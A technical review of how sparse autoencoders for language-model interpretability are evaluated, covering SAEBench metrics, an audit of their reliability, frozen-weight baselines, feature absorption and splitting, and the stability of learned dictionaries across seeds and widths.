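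The unlearning metric selects latents that fire often on hazardous biology text and rarely on Wikipedia text, and sets them to a negative value whenever they fire. It then measures how far accuracy drops on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The score is the largest drop across 16 settings, excluding any that push accuracy on unrelated subjects below 99%. Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing question sets for the test to be meaningful.

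### Which purposes the metrics cover

| Metric | Purpose it bears on | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Mathematical description (accuracy), and decompilation for a single layer | Whether latents match features |
| Automated interpretation | Labelling the parts, the step after a mathematical description | Whether the latent's direction is right, and whether the network uses it |
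| Sparse probing | Superposition | The latents' directions, and concepts without labelled data |
| Absorption | Superposition | Hierarchies other than spelling |
| RAVEL | Superposition | How many latents an edit needs |
| SCR | Superposition | Effects on the network itself, since only probes read the edited activations |
| TPP | Superposition | Effects on the network itself, as with SCR |
| Unlearning | Superposition, through its use in controlling behaviour | Whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed |

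Six of the eight metrics concern superposition, and they cover only a small part of each dictionary. Sparse probing at $k = 1$ uses at most 35 latents of an SAE that may have 65,000.

None of the metrics measures description length, so nothing in the suite penalizes a larger dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues found that loss recovered and interpretability improved steadily with width in public SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the directions of a million latents take about 2.4 billion numbers to specify, roughly the number of weights in the whole model. Three members of the SAEBench team explored an evaluation based on description length, but it isn't one of the suite's eight metrics.

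The standard benchmarks are also weak tests of whether an SAE helps decompile a network. Each metric evaluates one SAE at one layer, and none tests whether one layer's latents predict the next layer's. Loss recovered is partly relevant because it measures the damage from replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and a decompiled network would have to keep that damage small at every layer.

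### An audit of the scores

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published his audit of the suite in May 2026. It covers automated interpretation, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version, sae-probes, was added to the suite after SAEBench was published. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each probe by cross-validation. The audit omits absorption, which diagnoses one specific failure, and unlearning, which needs a model trained for chat.

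Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so that any variation came from the metric. If one score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two scores has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Because $s$ was estimated from only five runs, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. That threshold is 0.004 for sae-probes at $k = 1$ and 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents, though the average TPP score was only 0.094.

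A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also tested sparse probing, SCR and TPP on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Instead of concepts such as "French", he used the activity of individual features, such as whether feature 1,347 is active. He then compared each metric's ranking of 35 trained SAEs with their ranking by one-to-one matching, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

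On features that the SAEs had room to learn, the correlation between sparse probing scores and SAE quality ranged from 0.48 to 0.87. For TPP with 10 latents, the correlation was −0.03. For SCR, it fell from 0.65 with 10 latents to −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score lower.

Chanin also built an oracle, a perfect SAE whose dictionary consists of the 4,096 most frequent true features and whose latents take exactly the right values. Even when 10 latents were removed, the setting where SCR works best, SCR ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because SCR removes a fixed number of latents. The oracle holds a simple unwanted feature in a single latent, so zeroing ten also removes nine latents that stand for something else. If an SAE spreads the feature over ten latents, zeroing them removes only that feature. If this explanation is right, SCR gives lower scores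 for the one-to-one match between latents and features that it was meant to detect.

For the third test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents, SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs as training went on. Chanin takes this as a clear sign that the metrics are broken, since a barely trained SAE scores higher than a finished one.

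The decline at 500 latents is weaker evidence than it seems, because Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their patterns break down at that number, which is too large for a person to inspect. Training may also actually make an SAE worse at separating concepts, since merging features can lower the training loss. But SCR also fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs at 10 latents and at 20, the number SAEBench emphasises. This decline and the oracle's low rank are together a good reason to follow Chanin's advice and stop using SCR. TPP with 10 latents rose during training for all four SAEs, so the case against using it with few latents rests more on its noise and its near-zero correlation with true quality.

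Most research compares SAEs that are much more alike than these. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. He split the variance of each score into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and fluctuation during training. Random noise would push the variants' share above 0.20 less than once in a thousand times. The share exceeded 0.20 for only seven of 34 scores. Four were basic measurements: squared error, explained variance, the similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were sae-probes at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

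| Score | Average on one public SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Share of variance due to the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 0.763 | 0.004 | 0.27 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.09 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.05 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 | 0.05 |

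Chanin concludes that sae-probes is the most reliable metric he tested, and credits its larger set of tasks and better-tuned probes. A low share in the last column doesn't always mean the metric is flawed, though. The four variants clearly differ in reconstruction, but nobody knows whether they differ in how well they capture the model's features. If they don't, a good metric should show no difference between them.

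The audit weakens some of SAEBench's conclusions more than others. Matryoshka SAEs led on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The audit leaves little reason to trust SCR and TPP, and it didn't cover absorption. RAVEL and sparse probing are still useful, but they are more trustworthy for comparing very different architectures than for choosing between settings of one architecture. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 with one another on the four dissimilar SAEs, but only 0.08 on the four close variants.

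### Frozen baselines

Chanin's audit mostly compares trained SAEs with each other. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs that couldn't learn properly, because some of their parts were random and stayed that way. If a score shows that an SAE has learned the model's features, these crippled versions should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues built three kinds:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder, which decides when each latent fires, can learn.
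- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and may move, but after every training step the experimenters pull it back if its cosine similarity to its starting point has dropped below 0.8.
- In the frozen encoder, the pattern of inputs to which each latent responds is random, and only its firing threshold and its direction can learn.

After 5% of its training, when most of its directions had hardly moved, a normally trained JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. This led Korznikov and colleagues to suspect that SAEs reduce their error mainly by making good use of nearly random directions, which gave them the idea for the soft-frozen version.

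Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. The headline results compared the best baseline for each metric with the trained SAE. The baseline scored 0.87 and the SAE 0.90 on automated interpretation. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing, measured by RAVEL's disentanglement score. Their interpretation test used equal numbers of activating and random passages, so guessing would score 0.5, compared with 0.71 on SAEBench's test.

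The best baseline is not always the same one, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 show:

| Score | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

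No baseline here matches the trained SAE on every measure, so "close to" would describe these results better than "match". The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with each frozen version on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, using three seeds per version. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing at $k = 1$, and 20 of 30 for editing.

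Some of the closeness is noise. The probing gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin considers reliable for a single pair of scores at $k = 1$. At $k = 5$, where the metric is less noisy, the gaps grow to between 0.05 and 0.13. Korznikov and colleagues use the $k = 5$ results to answer the objection that SAEs might represent a feature with a group of latents instead of a single one. They consider the trained SAEs' advantage too small to support even that weaker claim, but it is larger than at $k = 1$, as one would expect if some concepts are spread over several latents.

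The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. Training can point that component anywhere perpendicular to the starting direction, so a latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to it at the start. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. The latents therefore almost certainly can't match a feature exactly under the constraint, but training can still align them with it far more closely than chance would.

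Korznikov and colleagues also tested tighter limits on how far each direction could move. When each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting point, the causal editing score on RAVEL fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. Even this limit lets a direction reach a similarity of about 0.3 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point. When the directions could not move, the RAVEL score dropped to 0.554, not far above the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would score. The causal editing result therefore depends on letting the directions move.

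On the other two layers tested with RAVEL, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52. The edits barely worked with any SAE on these layers, so the similar scores are little evidence that frozen SAEs can match trained ones.

### High scores and correct rankings

One of Chanin's control experiments helps explain why the frozen decoder does so well on probing. He took a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its directions among the latents, so that every latent fired at the right time but wrote the wrong direction. Its scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation barely changed. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and its SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero. Probing and automated interpretation depend only on when the latents fire, so they can't detect wrong directions.

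The frozen decoder is a weak control for these two metrics because its encoder is trained. The frozen encoder is a better control because its firing patterns are random, and it does clearly worse. Its probing score of 0.638 is about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from single raw entries of the activation, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Trained encoders therefore learn something that random ones lack. But a dictionary of random directions can still get high probing and interpretability scores if its encoder is trained, so neither score is evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

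RAVEL does depend on the directions, but the two papers seem to disagree about it. An SAE with entirely random weights scored 0.29 in Chanin's experiment, while the frozen baselines scored between 0.55 and 0.73 on the same layer. The scores probably differ because the frozen baselines still learned to reconstruct activations using their trainable parts. RAVEL puts the reconstruction into the network without correcting its errors, so an SAE that reconstructs badly disrupts the facts that should stay the same and can score below 0.5. RAVEL is much better at detecting such an SAE than one that reconstructs well but has the wrong directions.

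Chanin's finding that sparse probing is fairly reliable is compatible with the high scores of SAEs with random parts. In Chanin's control experiments, the entirely random SAE reached a probing accuracy of 0.744, against 0.858 for the trained one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the random SAE got about two thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, which raises every SAE's score, but a better dictionary can still score higher. A probing score of 0.8 therefore means little by itself, though a repeatable difference between two SAEs can indicate that one is better. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

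### Controls for a trustworthy evaluation

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap on each metric separately. The most informative baseline for probing and interpretation is the frozen encoder. For RAVEL it is the fully frozen decoder, together with an edit that does nothing. The frozen decoder isn't always fully random. In the version that did best overall, Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the spread of real activations, which raised its explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 without training any of the directions.

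Several seeds are necessary both for scoring an SAE and for training it. Scoring one SAE repeatedly measures the noise in the metric but not the variation between training runs, which can be larger. Among Chanin's close variants, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance in sparse probing scores at $k = 1$ and the variant for only 5%, so training each variant once would mostly have measured differences between seeds.

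Before using a metric on a language model, researchers can apply it to synthetic data and check that an oracle, meaning a perfect SAE, scores highest. This check would have exposed the problem with SCR. Synthetic data can also reveal when scores on a metric are too close to the maximum to distinguish between SAEs. At $k = 16$, nearly every trained SAE in Chanin's experiment had a probing accuracy above 0.99 on single features, though their matching scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretation and RAVEL have no such oracle, because they need real text or a real language model.

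Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method on RAVEL that shows how much an SAE could have achieved. It learns its own directions from labelled examples, and it scored 0.87. If doing nothing scores 0.5, the trained BatchTopK SAE, at 0.72, achieves about 60% of the supervised method's improvement, and the fully frozen decoder achieves about 15%. The supervised method had more parameters to fit and trained for longer, so flaws in the SAE don't account for all of the remaining 40%.

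## Do they separate concepts inside real language models?

The earliest evidence that SAEs separate concepts came from close study of individual latents. Bricken and colleagues examined an SAE with 4,096 latents in a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He read samples from across each one's range of activation strengths, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can seem to respond to only one in the samples that activate it most. He scored how specifically and consistently he could explain both the text and the next tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, while 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

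The team also checked a few latents in detail, including one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. When the team set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, and when they held it at its maximum, the model's output shifted toward Arabic script. No single neuron responds as specifically to Arabic. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

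These checks are good evidence for the latents tested, but the team picked latents whose contexts simple rules can identify, such as Arabic, Hebrew or DNA sequences. Neurons are also a weak baseline. And rating the text on which a latent fires reveals little about the text on which it should fire but doesn't. The Arabic latent, for instance, did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", where a different Arabic latent fired instead.

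### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same model. With 512 latents, the SAE had one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three, and with 16,384 many more, a pattern they called feature splitting. Of the three latents, one fires mainly on letters and another on digits. This distinction helps predict the next token because the tokeniser merges neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The team could not interpret the third latent until they noticed that it fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text, which researchers probably would not have thought to test for in advance.

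Researchers have since scaled SAEs to much larger models and to dictionaries with millions of latents, but much of the added capacity goes to finer versions of concepts that smaller dictionaries already contain. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller one, but more sparsely.

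Splitting can be harmless, since one can often find all the pieces and treat them as a group. It is harmful when no latent is left for the general concept. For example, an SAE may have latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation. If the network itself uses "punctuation mark" as a feature, the dictionary is missing that feature.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, the SAE still has a latent for the general concept, but that latent fails to fire on some examples of it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *A is for Absorption* by asking language models for the first letters of words. One public SAE for Gemma-2-2B has a latent that fires on tokens starting with S. It detects them fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a linear probe detects the S in the activation.

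On that token, a latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction has a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it affected the model's choice of first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from the latent, so the "short" latent was supplying the information about the S.

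They also proved that the sparsity penalty rewards this. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. The second feature never appears without the first. In the dictionary we would want, each feature has its own latent, and the token "short" activates both. Now change two things by an amount $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

- The first latent's encoder becomes $f_1 - \delta f_2$, so it responds less when "short" is present.
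- The second latent's decoder becomes $f_2 + \delta f_1$, so it contributes some of the "starts with S" direction itself.

The activation for "short" is $f_1 + f_2$. The first latent now fires at strength $1-\delta$ and the second at strength 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is exact for every value of $\delta$. But the summed strength of the two latents is $2-\delta$, which is lowest when $\delta = 1$ and the "starts with S" latent is silent. If $p_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_1$ the probability that only the first is, the average sparsity term is

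$$p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta) + p_1$$

If the general feature is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, full absorption lowers this term from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof allows the "short" latent's direction to grow longer, which SAE training usually doesn't. If the length stays at 1, the latent has to fire at strength $\sqrt2$ to compensate, and the term falls only to about 0.27, so the incentive is weaker but still there. In both cases, one latent is active on the token instead of two.

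Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data with these firing rates. The SAE had four latents for four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, so it had enough latents and no superposition to undo. It recovered all four features perfectly when they were independent, but learned the absorbed solution when one could appear only alongside another. Absorption does not require a strict hierarchy. In a variant where the specific feature appeared alone 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

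To measure absorption in language models, they looked for tokens on which the probe correctly detects a first letter but none of the main latents for that letter fire. They then ablated the active latents. A token counts as absorbed if ablating one latent that overlaps with the probe's direction has a clearly larger effect than ablating any other. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe correctly classifies as starting with that letter. This rate probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction.

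Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in SAEs that were sparser or had larger dictionaries. Changing the sparsity didn't solve the problem, and no SAE matched the probe at identifying first letters. First-letter latents tended to have high precision but low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision but high recall in those with a high L0.

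Absorption is a problem for anyone using a latent to monitor or remove a concept. Ablating the "starts with S" latent leaves in place the information that "short" starts with S, and this gap can't be seen in the examples on which the latent fires. The Arabic latent's gap at "al-" may be an early example of absorption, though Bricken and colleagues didn't test for that.

### What Matryoshka SAEs change

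Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by making it increase the reconstruction loss. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first block of the dictionary and the "short" latent is in a later one. The first block must reconstruct every activation by itself. On the token "short", its squared error is 1 if the "starts with S" latent fires and reconstructs $f_1$, and 2 if that latent is silent. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss for every such token, which can easily outweigh the gain in sparsity. This works only when the two latents are in different blocks, because latents in the same block are always included in the same reconstructions.

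Bussmann and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with a tree of features in 20 dimensions. When a child feature was active, its parent's latent stopped firing in a standard SAE but kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE, whose learned directions closely matched the true ones. For this test, they drew the block sizes at random at every training step, so no two latents were always in the same block. In language models, Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 of 40 had much less absorption than standard ones and slightly worse reconstruction.

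Matryoshka SAEs have worse reconstruction and are also especially prone to hedging, so choosing one partly replaces one kind of error with another. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting keeps the early latents general, but the same ones may not reappear in another training run.

### Swapping facts about cities

If an SAE separates two concepts, we should be able to change one in the network without changing the other. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, using the country and continent data from the RAVEL benchmark. They used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, could name correctly. They replaced part of one city's activation with the corresponding part from another. If the part taken from Tokyo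 contains only the country, putting it into Toronto's activation should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. They also tried the reverse, changing the continent and keeping the country.

They swapped neurons, the latents of four public SAEs, or directions from distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS is a supervised method that learns a rotation of the activation space from examples of successful swaps. For each method, they used 70% of the city pairs to train a mask that selects which neurons, latents or directions to swap. The score averages the percentage accuracy on the fact that should change and on the fact that should stay the same, measured on held-out pairs.

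| Parts swapped | Layer 1, change country | Layer 1, change continent | Layer 5, change country | Layer 5, change continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Joseph Bloom's ReLU SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Two SAEs from Apollo Research | 54 and 59 | 52 and 57 | 44 and 44 | 39 and 40 |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that SAEs struggle to match even neurons. The separate accuracies suggest a worse result, because neurons may not separate the facts at all. With neurons, the country was right 96–98% of the time and the continent only 46–49%, whichever fact was supposed to change. The mask in layer 1 replaced 89% of the neurons to change the country and 12% to change the continent.

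Two trivial strategies would achieve similar results. Replacing the whole activation always changes the country, and it leaves the continent unchanged when both cities are on the same one. Doing nothing always preserves the country, and it gives the "new" continent in those same cases. If slightly under half of the city pairs share a continent, both strategies would score about 73. The best SAE had nearly the same pattern of accuracies as the neurons, so its score of 70–73 is little evidence of separation.

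Low scores don't always mean that the latents mix the two facts. Bloom's SAE scored badly in layer 1, but its reconstruction alone, with no swap, made the model lose about half of its correct answers. In layer 5, the two Apollo SAEs preserved between 61% and 84% of the correct answers and still scored no higher than 44, so poor reconstruction probably doesn't fully explain their low scores.

The DAS result shows that the network has directions that separate country from continent, at least for these cities. The training and test pairs use the same 40 cities, and DAS fits a whole rotation, so its advantage might shrink on new cities. But the gap is large, and it also appeared in SAEBench's RAVEL results for Gemma-2-2B.

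Absorption might explain why the SAEs failed. A country determines its continent, so the two facts form the same kind of hierarchy as "short" and "starts with S". If a latent for French cities has absorbed the direction for Europe, swapping it for a latent for Japanese cities changes the continent too. Chaudhary and Geiger didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, SAEs should do better on pairs of facts where neither implies the other.

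### Dominant and redundant latents

Most evaluations weight all latents equally, although a few latents account for a large share of the activity. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that the latents should together form "atomic interpretable units". By this they mean that latents and concepts should match one to one, with no concept missing, no latent unused and few latents active at once. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs, mostly on small models, and ranked each SAE's latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on a token.

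In a test of whether each latent stands for one concept, a language model described the latent from examples. A language model then received the description and three new examples, on which the latent was weakly, moderately and strongly active, and had to rank them by activation strength. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. The order was right 61.8% of the time on average for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The dominant latents scored lower in about 65% of the SAEs. The gap was largest for BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, at 5–6 percentage points, and was not significant for JumpReLU SAEs.

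Zhang and Wang interpret this as hidden polysemanticity in the latents that matter most. The pattern seems real, since it persisted when they compared latents that fire equally often and also appeared in synthetic data that required no language model judge. But a gap of 2.3 points is small, and both groups are far above chance. Dominance is also a poor measure of importance, because a latent can be very active without having much effect on the output. Zhang and Wang nevertheless describe dominant latents as those contributing most to the model's computation.

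They also found that dominant latents are more redundant. They called two latents redundant if their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In one example from Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The two latents fired together on only 7 tokens, out of 316 firings for the first and 57 for the second. Yet adding either latent's direction to the activation had almost the same effect on the model's predictions (cosine similarity 0.94). Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, because the SAE seems to have divided one direction between latents that fire in different contexts.

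Sharding overlaps with the problems described above. Bricken and colleagues had already observed that split latents have similar directions, and one of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts. They took these to be finer features, whereas Zhang and Wang treat them as duplicates. Absorption can also look like sharding. In the example with $\delta = 1$, the two latents never fire together, but the directions $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ have a similarity of 0.71, just above the threshold. The experiment with "the" and "whose" is more informative than the similarity count because it tests whether the network responds to the two directions the same way.

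### Choosing latents by activity or by effect

Researchers who want to change a behaviour usually pick the latents whose activity correlates with it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* whether these are the latents that affect the behaviour when someone intervenes on them. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed this probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation much less.

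Part of an activation can correlate with a network's output without affecting it. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it does nothing. Observing the network on ordinary text can't reveal this, because the two numbers never differ there. Splitting and absorption can create similar situations by spreading one concept over several latents whose activities depend on each other.

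The alternative is to use the network's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the activation. If an intervention changes the activation $h$ by $\Delta(h)$ and $F$ is the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, the predicted average effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla F(h)\big]$$

Ablating a latent with activation strength $z$ and direction $d$ subtracts $z\,d$ from the model's activations at each token where the latent fires. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for all latents at once.

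Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with a linear probe's across four models and eleven tasks, from recalling capitals to simple arithmetic. When ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance partly because it read only the last token of the prompt. It therefore predicted no effect for latents that fire only on earlier tokens, and predictions of no effect were counted as wrong.

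The fairer comparison is between sets of latents. Guo and colleagues chose up to ten latents per task with each method and ablated them on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient, in every combination of model and task. Their advantage over sets chosen by a more elaborate statistical method was less consistent, though their average effect was still larger in three of the four models. The gradient predicts effects reliably only for moderate changes to a latent's activation. When the team raised a latent to five times its highest observed activation, the prediction was badly off in most cases.

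Some SAEs may therefore have failed at editing because the experimenters picked the wrong latents. This doesn't explain the SAEs' failure in the city experiment, though, because Chaudhary and Geiger trained their masks on the results of the swaps. A large effect also doesn't show that a latent stands for a single concept, since a latent that mixes several concepts could have an even larger effect.

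### Human labels and the network's own concepts

Nearly all of these tests begin with a concept that a person chose. A defender of SAEs can reply that the network may use different concepts, so an SAE could find the network's features and still fail a test built on human labels. The base64 latents support this reply, because the SAE distinguished encoded text from other base64 before anyone had thought of that category, and a score based on human labels would not reflect that. Zhang and Wang accept a version of this point about their own criteria, which depend on a list of concepts at a chosen level of detail.

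The reply is much weaker when an experiment shows that the network itself uses the labelled concept. In the spelling experiment, removing the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent removed the latent's effect on the model's answer. In the city experiment, swapping the DAS directions changed the country but not the continent. An SAE could have passed this test even if it had a separate latent for each country, because the mask could select as many latents as it needed. The network might still build these directions out of finer features that an SAE finds, but then some group of latents should be able to reproduce the swap.

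The reply also can't explain the SAE's poor result on the Sparse Transformer, where the SAE was judged against the network's own vectors rather than human labels. Language models aren't normally designed to be this sparse, though.

A fair test on ordinary language models would first use interventions to show that the network can change one property without the other, including on cities or words not used in training. It would then allow any number of latents, chosen by their effects. It would add back whatever the SAE's reconstruction leaves out, so that poor reconstruction doesn't count as a failure to separate concepts. It would also report the scores for replacing the whole activation and for doing nothing, since either might have matched the best SAE in the city experiment.

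## Do the features belong to the network, or to the method and the data?

Researchers can also test an SAE without human labels by retraining it with different random starting values, a different number of latents, or different text. None of these changes alters the network's weights, so the network's features stay the same. If the SAE's dictionary changes, some of its contents come from the method or the data.

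### Changing the dictionary's size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of atomic units, meaning units that don't divide into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small and also used two public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

In their first experiment, SAE stitching, Leask and colleagues insert latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. An SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent, so they can add a term from another SAE. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the stitched SAE is counting the same information twice, so they replace the old latents it resembles with the new one. Trying every combination would take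 too long, so they classify latents by cosine similarity instead. In GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its similarity to every direction in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it fires, the smaller SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's is only 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore missing something, not just describing it coarsely. But some of the larger SAE's other latents each resembled several of the smaller one's, as if training had merged them. The six-latent dictionary for the triangle had the same defect, which optimizing for sparsity favors.

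To see whether large SAEs contain such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the dictionary directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries partly consist of combinations of latents found in small ones.

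The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, far more than the 5% or so that the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain. But feature splitting could account for some of the 55%. If a large dictionary holds many near-copies of a latent, a single meta-latent can rebuild them all, even without any merging.

A direction that can be split into parts can still be a single unit for the network. For example, GPT-2 might use a separate Einstein feature to recall facts about him, and give that feature a direction close to those for physics and Germany. The meta-latent for the capital E may be a sign of absorption.

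Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a complete dictionary of atomic features, and they advise researchers to choose the width that suits the task. They tested only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results show that a larger dictionary does not simply fill the gaps in a smaller one, because the added latents bring in both new information and new mergers of features.

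### Changing the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder weights and once by their dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

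The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing well. Its closest match in another run fires on fragments of longer words. Anyone who trains a single SAE therefore misses some interpretable latents. Overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew wider or used more latents per token, and rose with longer training.

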